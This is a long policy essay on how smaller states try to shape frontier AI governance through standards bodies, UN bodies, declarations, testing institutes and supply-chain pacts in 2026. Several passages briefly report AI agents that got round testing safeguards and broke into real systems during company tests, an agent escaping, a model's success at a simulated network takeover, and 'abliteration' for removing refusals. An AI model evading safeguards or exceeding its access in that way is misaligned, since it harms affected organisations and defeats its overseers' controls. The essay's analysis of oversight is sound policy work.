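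MCP was a de facto standard well before a neutral foundation took it over, and the foundation did not give governments votes. Its leading members at the launch were American companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A ministry that wants assistants to work with its records will probably use MCP because the available products do, and it then also adopts the designers' security decisions. The first version had no standard way for a server to check whether a request was authorised. The designers added one in March 2025, when many people were already using the protocol.

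MCP is nonetheless about the least troubling case of a company setting a standard for everyone else. Anthropic can't withdraw it from a country as it withdrew Fable, the text is public, and an engineer in Tallinn can propose a change without joining a delegation. A small state with good programmers may get further this way than in a committee, but it can't insist on its changes, because the maintainers decide which ones to accept.

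MCP could still become a formal standard. The Linux Foundation has done this before with SPDX, a format for listing software components, which ISO and IEC adopted in 2021. National bodies would then have equal votes on MCP, but thousands of companies would already have built the specification into their products. The national bodies would be in much the same position as the countries that voted on Microsoft's file format.

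### Little about frontier risks

Taking part in the standards bodies gives smaller states little say over the most dangerous models, because formal standards hardly deal with them. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assess its risks, assign responsibility and keep improving. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how a system may affect people and society. A developer could use either to organise its work on the risk of biological weapons or cyberattacks, but neither specifies which capabilities to test for or what result should stop a release. Anthropic obtained a 42001 certificate in January 2025. A year later it dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, and nothing in the standard required it to keep the pledge.

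SC 42's plans from 2025 come somewhat closer. They include work on reporting AI incidents, the risks of generative AI, and testing. One group aimed to work on data management for AI agents within a year. The plans mention artificial general intelligence once, as a "potential AGI related topic" that one working group might take up in five years or more. For comparison, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

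Part of the reason is speed, since Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview twice in less time than the normal ballots take. Another is that the people who have tested frontier models for dangerous capabilities work mostly for a few developers and government institutes, and some of what they know is too hazardous to publish in a standard. They also disagree about how to measure these dangers, and a committee that works by consensus can't resolve that disagreement for them. SC 42 also writes standards for every organisation that uses AI, from banks to hospitals, and very few of them will ever train a frontier model.

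The European Commission asked for standards on high-risk uses and left frontier models to the Code of Practice, which took less than a year to write. That was probably the right choice given how late JTC 21 has been, but it gave countries outside the EU even less of a role in the Code than they would have had in an international standard.

Incident reporting and the security of model weights would suit a standards committee better than capability thresholds do. An incident report needs the same basic facts whichever model is involved, such as when the developer found out, what the agent reached and whom the developer told. If SC 42 agreed on a format, Australia could cite it in its 2027 bill, and developers would have little reason to object to sending Canberra the same form they send Brussels. Rules for protecting model weights from theft could build on decades of security standards. A small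 delegation could lead either project if it found four other countries willing to send experts.

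## Smaller states turn to the United Nations

The technical committees have done so little about frontier risks that many governments worried about those risks have turned to the United Nations as another place to negotiate. There, a prime minister can raise the subject in person, and a majority in the General Assembly can create and fund a new body. But the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are only recommendations, so they cannot oblige OpenAI to open a model to inspectors or stop the US government from cutting off a customer.

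### A scientific panel and an annual meeting

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two AI bodies without a vote. One, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel writes an annual report and shorter interim briefs on what research shows about AI's benefits and risks. The resolution requires the annual report to be "non-prescriptive", so the experts can report that a type of safeguard fails but cannot recommend a law to replace it.

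The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss the Panel's findings and compare their policies. Neither body deals with military uses or can demand information from a developer.

The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of experts by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 members did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. This was one of the few times smaller states outvoted the United States on AI, though the vote only appointed scientists to the Panel.

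The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the ITU's annual AI for Good summit. Its formal outcome is a summary by the two co-chairs, so no government had to accept any wording or promise anything. That makes it easy for rivals to attend, but a government unhappy with a developer's conduct can only complain there, without getting a decision. The next meeting is due in New York in 2027.

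The Panel was more pointed on 21 September, when it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" and called for new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the Panel's first thematic brief and invited outside experts, including people at frontier developers and safety institutes, to contribute to the Panel's work. The Panel needs their help because much of the best evidence, such as the logs of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, belongs to the companies.

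### What Washington will and won't sign

The United States signs some international texts on AI but not others. In February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to endorse a summit statement in Paris that called for coordinating "international governance". Katz (2025) reported in *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'* that 60 countries and organisations signed it, including China and India. At the next summit, in New Delhi a year later, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration. India listed 88 countries and international organisations as endorsers when it published the text.

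The New Delhi declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. It calls for wider access to computing power, data and training, and it supports a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for testing AI systems. Everything in it is voluntary. For a country like Kenya, the promise of wider access matters at least as much as frontier safety, but the declaration doesn't specify who will pay for it or which models it covers. It did not help the governments that lost access to Mythos four months later.

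Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the same summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. In September he told the UN Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Trump had told the General Assembly a few days earlier that he rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

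This makes little sense as a description of the Panel or the Dialogue, since neither controls anything. Kratsios's word "drift" suggests he worries instead that a body that only talks will later acquire powers. That has happened in other fields, and American officials also have reason to fear that a UN inspectorate would let Chinese or Russian experts study American models. But the same argument would rule out almost any multilateral discussion, including ones that could help the United States learn about dangerous models elsewhere.

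China takes the opposite position in public. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should soon form a "consensus-based global governance framework". Requiring consensus would let any government, including Beijing, block a rule it disliked. China has also founded its own AI organisation outside the UN.

### What the Call for Control asks for

The most ambitious attempt so far came from Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how Støre recruited other leaders by text message. Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." On 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, Støre and Stubb published the result, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland,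 2026).

Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries signed at launch, along with Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Eight of the countries were EU members, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates also signed, but no country in Latin America did. The text stayed open to others, and the version the Dutch government published a day later listed 21 countries, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

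The Call's first demand is that companies develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It is unclear what "mandatory" means here, because the demand is addressed to companies and only a government can make testing compulsory. The EU already requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models. Most of the other signatories would need to pass a law at home, as Australia has since said it will.

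Pre-deployment testing would also have done little about the incidents that prompted the Call, which mentions AI systems that got round testing safeguards and broke into real systems. At Hugging Face and in the Medicare breach, this happened during a company's own tests, and a rule that requires tests before release doesn't govern how safely the developer runs them. Independent evaluators could help if they were present during development. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* noted that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just proposed giving them the kind of access employees have. The Call asks only for "sufficient access" and doesn't say when evaluators should get it.

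The second demand is that governments and regional organisations coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have scientific capacity and "trusted evaluation". The signatories could do much of this without American consent. If OpenAI tells the European Commission that an agent has entered a server in Nairobi, the Commission could tell the Kenyan government the same day, provided the AI Act's confidentiality rules allow it. Canada or Singapore could offer its testers' help to Kenya. Of the three demands, this one depends least on anyone other than the signatories, so progress on it would be a fair test of how serious they are.

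The third demand is for UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Much of the wording leaves room for retreat. An institution could enable verification without carrying it out, and the text doesn't specify who would set the thresholds or what the assembled states could do once a model crossed one. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call creates no agency, technical thresholds or binding tests.

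The Call also says almost nothing about losing access to AI models, a problem many of the signatories had faced that summer. Canada and Germany had both experienced the June cutoff. The leaders want to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, but none of their three demands would give a country notice before Washington or a company cuts it off, or a way to appeal. Even if an institution met every demand, its members could still lose access to the models it inspected. The leaders may have left the subject out to attract more signatures, or because they thought it didn't belong in a text about safety.

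The vagueness helps explain how the American-aligned Emirates could sign a text that Washington opposes. It also drew criticism from Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch. He said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wanted the EU and the American government to enforce existing laws, with prison for executives and fines in the billions. He is right about the timing, but EU enforcement covers only models that affect the EU, and American prosecutors answer to a president who has rejected controls, so Kenya and Kazakhstan need controls that do not depend on Brussels or Washington.

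### Why Britain, Japan and India stayed out

The Jakarta Post noted that the launch list lacked Britain, France, Japan and India as well as the two superpowers. Of the first four, only Britain's government publicly offered an alternative that week. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that Britain would be an "honest broker" and use its coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on one set of global principles for frontier AI. Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that Burnham said this plan would bring in initiatives from others, including Norway's.

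Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister who criticised Burnham for not signing, suggested a second reason. He thought the government wanted to stay in step with the United States partly because the AI Security Institute gives Britain special access to American models. If he is right, that access already limits Britain's diplomacy. Jones saw no reason why Britain could not sign anyway. Canada and Australia signed, though they also depend on American models and intelligence.

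Burnham's plan is otherwise close to the Call. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes a proposed "Manchester Compact" with four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors

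The main difference is that the United States and China are both in the G20, so Burnham needs them to agree. A G20 text they both endorsed would matter more than the Call, but the United States could also remove anything important from it. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a summary of Politico's reporting, says that Burnham will probably begin with private talks and aim for an agreement at the Manchester summit in November 2027.

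In November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to look for ways their initiatives could support each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statement creates no legal obligations. France has pursued a separate Paris Call on AI safety, although Macron had been discussing regulation with Carney around the time Støre was gathering support.

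One can only guess why Japan and India did not sign the Call. Both had asked Washington for access to Mythos, and signing a text that Trump was about to denounce could have hurt their chances. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Germany also needed American goodwill and still signed. India may also have preferred the New Delhi declaration, which it wrote as host and which puts access first. Without them, the Call lacks the signatures of a country whose companies supply important chip-making materials and of the most populous country in the world.

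### The superpowers talk to each other

Four days after the Call, following Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Trump played down the subject, telling reporters he would rather not work more closely with China because the United States was ahead, and "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

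No other country has a seat at the talks between the United States and China. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), an opinion article in The Brussels Times, concludes that neither superpower intends to slow down and that the rest of the world, Europe included, is "not part of the conversation". The second point is hard to dispute, but talks between two governments can still protect others. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 reduced the risk of accidental nuclear war for everyone, and it probably worked better with two users than it would have with 100.

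The comparison is weaker for the incidents of 2026, because the victims were often outside both superpowers. If an American AI agent got into Chinese government servers, China could now hear about it through an official channel, whereas Australia, in the same position, would still depend on an email from the company. The United States could offer its allies the same warnings and give up almost nothing, and this would be a more modest request than those in the Call.

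### Could an agency inspect frontier AI?

Støre compared his proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its inspectors measure the material, install cameras and seals, and compare what they find with each country's records. If material is missing, the agency's board can report the country to the Security Council.

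An AI agency would have several possible things to inspect, none as convenient as uranium:

| Object of inspection | What inspectors could check | Who would have to let them in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Number of chips, electricity use, owners and tenants | Host state and operator | The count does not show what the chips are computing |
| Training runs | Total computing power, from the operator's logs | Developer, operator and their governments | Better methods get the same ability from less computing power |
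| Finished models | Dangerous capabilities before release | Developer | The developer can go on training after the test |
| Stored weights | Protection against theft | Developer | A thief can copy them and leave the original in place |
| Incident records | What an agent reached and when the developer knew | Developer | The developer chooses what to log |

Data centres are the best place to start because they are large, use a lot of electricity and contain chips from very few manufacturers. The hardest problem is that someone can copy a model's weights without anything going missing. By contrast, a plant that has lost about eight kilograms of plutonium, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb, has less than it should.

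The greater difficulty is getting the countries that would be inspected to consent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material, and in return they can expect help with civilian nuclear technology. The treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept any inspections. They have volunteered some civilian sites, and the United States can exclude anything it considers important to its national security. Støre's agency would instead inspect the countries that already have the dangerous technology, at the request of those that don't.

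A faithful copy of the IAEA would send inspectors to Johor and Jakarta to check what customers do with American chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to volunteer. Washington has already built part of that system for itself through its November chip rule, which requires foreign data centres that want American chips to disclose their customers. The IAEA precedent is therefore less helpful to non-developers than it first appears. The nuclear powers' voluntary inspections do offer a starting point, since the United States and China could each open a few sites without accepting that anyone had a right to inspect the rest.

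A full agency would need the consent of both governments, and in the United States a formal treaty also needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. At the General Assembly, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a less demanding option, a UN framework convention like the one on climate change. Countries that joined the climate convention in 1992 accepted general duties and left most of the detailed targets for later. This approach helps bring in reluctant states but doesn't ensure that they stay. The United States never ratified the first binding targets, has twice left the Paris Agreement, and in January 2026 announced that it would leave the convention itself.

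Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis and Carney once chaired. That board has no treaty and no inspectors. National regulators and central banks agree on standards there and apply them to their own banks. A body on this model would be quicker to set up than one modelled on the IAEA, but the Financial Stability Board works because the countries with the largest banks take part. A technology body without American regulators would have hardly any frontier developers to regulate.

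States without frontier developers can contribute before Washington agrees to anything. They host a minority of the world's AI computing power, some of it in data centres that serve American companies. Norway or the Emirates could make inspection a condition of building there and let experts from other countries test methods for checking a training run. Companies could build elsewhere, so several host countries would have to impose the condition together. A working method would not win Washington's consent, but it would remove the excuse that nobody knows how to inspect a data centre without exposing trade secrets. Governments could also pool evidence from incidents on their own networks, which developers do not control.

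### A treaty that penalises developers

If persuasion fails, middle powers could try pressure. Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed in 2025 that middle powers agree to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Members would check each other's compliance and penalise outside countries that went ahead, starting with trade restrictions. The pressure would increase as more countries joined.

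Most of them would give up little under the first part, a promise not to build superintelligence, because none of the signatories of the Call is close to building it. The penalties would be harder for them, because members would be imposing them on the countries that supply their cloud services, their chips and in many cases their defence.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, successfully used trade in this way. It banned members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, so staying out meant losing customers. But the United States was one of its strongest supporters. Norway and Canada have more experience of acting without the United States. They helped lead the campaign for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, China and Russia never joined. Three countries that signed the Call, Finland, Estonia and Latvia, have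 recently left that treaty because they feel threatened by Russia. They would be just as likely to leave an AI treaty if it put American protection at risk.

The coalition behind the Call also lacks most of the countries that could withhold supplies. The Netherlands, the home of ASML, signed, as did Germany, which supplies the optics for ASML's machines. Japan and South Korea, which supply essential materials and memory chips, did not sign at launch, and Taiwan is not a UN member. A Dutch embargo would hurt chip factories planned for the late 2020s but would not shut down any data centre now in use. The United States could retaliate much faster, as it showed in June. The EU already has a less drastic instrument in the AI Act.

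Whether a harsher treaty is justified depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, said in September that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing the human race by the end of the decade. A government that believed this should accept even a ruinous trade war to reduce the risk. The leaders who signed the Call warned of "serious risks to safety and security", but none of their three demands includes a penalty.

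## Public testing institutes and the Paris Call

A government that wants to judge a warning like Hubinger's needs to know what the newest models can do. If it has no frontier developer at home, it usually learns this from a system card, the report a company publishes with a new model. The company chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides which results to publish. It may do this honestly, but it has a product to sell, and a health ministry in Nairobi cannot tell what the company left out. A public testing institute lets a government check some of the company's claims itself, for far less than the cost of building a model.

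### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It belongs to the science ministry and has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom used to work for the leading developers. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, one-eighth of what the British institute gets. That puts the British institute's budget at about $80 million, a thirtieth of Japan's first allocation to Noetra. It should soon have more, because the latest national budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, though 10 Downing Street did not give the institute's share.

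Developers often let the institute test a model before release. Sometimes they switch off some of the model's safeguards for the testers, who would learn little about how well it can plan a cyberattack if it refused to try. The testers also try to get round the safeguards, to find out how long a determined user would need to do so.

For example, the institute tested Mythos Preview in April 2026 on a simulated company network that its staff had built. An attacker could take over the network in 32 steps, which the staff estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever done so. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that Mythos could break into a bank's well-defended network. But the evaluation gave British ministers independent evidence for the warning they sent to company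 leaders that month.

All this access is voluntary. Britain's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are not legally binding, and no British law requires a developer to hand over a model. On 30 November 2026 Burnham was still "offering" companies the institute's help with independent evaluation. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was considering a law to make companies report serious incidents. Britain would learn about incidents sooner under such a law, but the institute would not gain a right to test models.

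The institute also advises the government on how worried it should be about AI. In a letter that Burnham asked it to publish, the institute said it believed, but was not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier. A prime minister without a testing institute would have had to rely mostly on such calls.

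### Japan's smaller institute

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, inside a government information technology agency. It had about 30 staff at the end of 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said she wanted to double that number quickly and eventually reach about 200, as in Britain. Much of its published work helps Japanese companies test their own systems, with evaluation guides and a free testing tool. In October 2026 the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, told ministers to strengthen the institute further and review Japan's AI law, according to the prime minister's office. He left the details of stronger AI governance until after the new year.

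With 30 people, Japan's institute can still find problems that a foreign developer misses, such as a model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Japanese. It will have more trouble getting access to models before release. In return for access, the British institute can offer developers help from a large team, backed by a government with classified knowledge of cyberattacks and biological weapons that a company cannot get by hiring. Japan has less to offer, so it gains more than Britain does from sharing the work.

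### The international network

In 2024, after the Seoul summit, governments created what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The United States chaired its first meeting, in San Francisco that November.

Its members run joint tests, mainly to improve their methods. Two institutes can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions because they worded a question differently or allowed a different number of attempts. If the British institute had given Mythos only one attempt at the simulated network, the institute would have had about a 70% chance of reporting a failure. In their second exercise, the members put the same harmful requests to two models in ten languages and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside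 English. In July 2025 they tested whether agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. Singapore's institute, based at a university, led much of this work.

The first two exercises used open-weight models. This suits small members like Kenya, which can test them without a developer's permission, but the strongest models are closed.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The Trump administration had already removed "safety" from the American institute's name. The new title probably made it easier for the United States to remain a member, since members can measure a model without committing to restrict it. Membership also does not oblige American companies to give other members, such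 as Kenya or Japan, models to test.

### What the Paris signatories promised

On 9 November 2026 Macron convened about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many by video, and published the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Unlike September's Call for Control, which only governments signed, it also contains promises by companies. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the French presidency called it the first declaration to gather company commitments to a coordinated international response. That is true only in a narrow sense, because companies had already made joint safety promises at Seoul. Google and Meta were among them, but did not sign in Paris.

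In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agree to publish their "non-sensitive" findings in a standard format and create a public repository. If the repository holds test methods as well as results, a small institute could reuse a test that took the British months to design, though developers could also train their models on any published questions. The most important findings about weapons and cyberattacks will usually be too sensitive to publish, so a country outside the group may still not see the results it most needs.

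In the second commitment, on responsibility, governments recognise that their laws should make clear who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses a border. Such laws would have helped Australia after the Medicare breach, but the governments do not promise to pass them. The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. France, Finland and the Netherlands have such standards in the EU's AI Act. A country that has none would first have to write or adopt some.

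Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way that fits "existing practices and arrangements". OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore keep this promise without giving testers more access than they do now. The promise to have a way of shutting models down is firmer, and it covers training and internal use, where the summer's incidents happened. But it applies only to operations within the developer's control, so it doesn't cover open-weight models that someone has downloaded. For those models, the developers only acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's refusals by editing its weights.

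The third commitment is to share information and warn each other early. The signatories see value in classifying incidents the same way and reporting serious ones quickly, and they will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments promise more here than developers do, because they commit to giving employees a confidential way to report systemic risks without retaliation. But nothing in the text would oblige France to tell Kenya if a French official learned through such a channel that an agent had escaped.

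None of these promises has a deadline or a penalty. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, adds that there are no shared limits on risk, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks means of enforcement. CeSIA is right, though the two frontier developers that signed might have refused if there had been penalties. It is fairer to criticize the signatories for not setting a date for the repository or a common incident form, since neither would restrict anyone's models.

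### Who signed, and why Britain and Japan did not

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. So did four research and civil society organisations, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

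The United States did not sign the declaration, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign either. Most of the countries behind the Call for Control, including Germany, Australia, Singapore and Kenya, have not signed. The declaration remains open to new signatories, so some may join later.

The Dutch government published a different list, with nine states and nine companies. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and leaves out Sakana AI. It is wrong about Japan at least, since Kihara said on 10 November that his government had decided not to sign, according to El Balad. The nine states are France and the eight other countries whose leaders joined the meeting, so a Dutch official may have copied the list of participants. The Canadian text also omits the word "verification", which the French and Dutch versions include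 among the urgent priorities.

Kihara said Japan did not want to prejudge any approach at this stage. Takaichi said in a statement that countries could make frontier AI safe in various ways, including different forms of oversight. She promoted the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary principles for developers that Japan launched through the G7 in 2023, and said Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon. Timing may also have mattered, since Jiji Press reported that France had announced the meeting only late in the previous week, which left Tokyo little time to examine a text or ask for changes. Japan's refusal did not bind its companies, and Tokyo-based Sakana AI signed.

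The British government gave no comparable public explanation. When it refused to sign a different Paris statement in February 2025, a spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity and did not address national security enough, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. That objection would be weaker now, because the new declaration deals with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. More likely, Burnham did not want to complicate his G20 plan by signing a text that Washington had just declined. At the meeting he offered the British institute's expertise and described his plans for the G20, Libnanews (2026) reported. Downing Street's long account of his AI policy three weeks later did not mention the Paris Call, and neither Britain nor Japan appears to have signed since.

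The Paris signatories want the international network to make test results easier to compare, but Britain, which coordinates that network and has its best-known institute, has not signed. Its absence may matter little in practice. Burnham has since promised to open the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries, and it will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. If he keeps that promise, Norway could get help from British testers whether or not Britain signs.

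### Can testers hold a developer to account?

A developer can stop cooperating with a public institute at any time. Nobody has explained why the British institute still lacked access to Mythos 5.1 in September. The lack of access may have been temporary, but the institute had no legal means of compelling the developer to provide it. The US government can also interrupt access, since the Commerce Department's June letter, as worded, covered British government testers too.

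This also puts pressure on the institute, whose staff know that they may not get the next model if they publish a damaging report. No evidence has emerged that they have softened a result for this reason. But the institute's main public finding about Mythos agreed with what Anthropic had already said about the model, so it is a poor test of whether their relationship could survive a serious disagreement.

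Supporters of voluntary testing reply that results constrain developers anyway. The best evidence is the reports that testers gave companies privately. OpenAI said in 2025 that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that some had led it to repair the software or retrain its filters. Those repairs benefited customers everywhere, including in countries with no institute. But OpenAI had to give the testers access first, and it decided which repairs to make.

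Publication works less directly. No published finding by the institute is known to have made a company cancel a release, but a finding can give someone with more power a reason to act. A bank supervisor could order banks to prepare for a capability that the British had demonstrated, and a hospital could refuse to buy a model whose safeguards had failed. The EU's AI Office could use the same finding to justify demanding documents under threat of fines. A state without an institute or a large market can use published results in its own purchasing at almost no cost.

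A company that refused access could also face public pressure if people heard about it, but the gap over Mythos 5.1 came to light only through an anonymous source. If the institute regularly published which models it had asked to test, when it got them and which safeguards were switched off, a company that stopped cooperating would have to explain itself to customers and parliaments. The Paris repository would be a good place for this list. Institutes can also test any publicly sold model as ordinary customers, but only after its release and with the safeguards on, and they cannot test models that the company keeps for itself.

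A legal right of access would be more reliable than embarrassment. The AI Office has had this right since August, but it has much less experience of testing than the British institute, which has no such right. The AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so British testers might be able to work under the Commission's powers. The Commission would have to accept a foreign government's staff in a sensitive investigation, and the British government would risk losing the companies' goodwill, on which its own access depends.

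## Pax Silica and China's AI organization compete for members

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, and each was recruiting members for its own group. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. Most members of both groups are countries without frontier developers, and some American officials want these countries to choose between the two.

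### What Pax Silica's members promise

Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. In the text published by the Australian Department of Industry, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), members agree to work together on the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and "frontier foundation models". They want to depend less on unreliable suppliers and protect private companies from subsidised competition. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their respective rules on sensitive technology. The declaration does not name China, and the State Department said at the time that it was not trying to isolate any one country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi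 meeting* (2026).

The Pax Silica declaration is not binding. Its most valuable provision for a country without a frontier developer is that members "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. Six months later, the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Mythos and Fable, including those in all six other founding countries. This did not break the declaration, because a promise to "endeavor" sets no minimum level of access or notice period.

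Qatar signed on 12 January 2026, the United Arab Emirates two days later and India on 20 February. Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway followed in the spring. At a summit in Washington in late June, the State Department announced the largest group of new members, including Germany, Greece, Portugal, Kazakhstan and several Latin American countries. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August. Canada attended as an observer but did not join.

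The EU also joined in June, less than two weeks after the cutoff. Critics in Europe feared that membership would limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls and chip policy. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) instead presented international cooperation as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty", alongside a new law to strengthen its chip industry. France did not sign in its own name. The declaration contains no firm guarantee of access to American models, although the Commission had rarely had a better reason to ask for one.

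Thirty-five countries, including many Pax Silica members, signed a separate statement on "AI opportunity" at the June summit. The statement commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration on regulatory policy* (2026). Australia signed it, but five months later its government promised mandatory rules for frontier developers, so the commitment evidently did not constrain it much.

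A member may face more specific requests in private. The Philippines plans a 4,000-acre industrial zone under Pax Silica at New Clark City, north of Manila. In May Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency responsible for the site, said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity. He said his government had refused. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said he wanted legal certainty for investors. Under either account, the Philippines insisted on its own law and stayed in the group.

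### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the declaration and the State Department's announcement. The declaration defines two things that the signatories will protect together. The first is sensitive technology that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage, or economic leverage over the members, if it were stolen or transferred to them. The second is the critical infrastructure that AI supply chains rely on, such as ports, power systems and communications networks.

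The signatories also agreed to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, on:

- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in important sectors
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

This is more concrete than the December text, but the declaration contains no list of controlled goods, no deadline and no exemption from American licences. Within a day of the signing, the Commerce Department released a new chip rule that required licences for many shipments to two of the signatories, Singapore and the Emirates.

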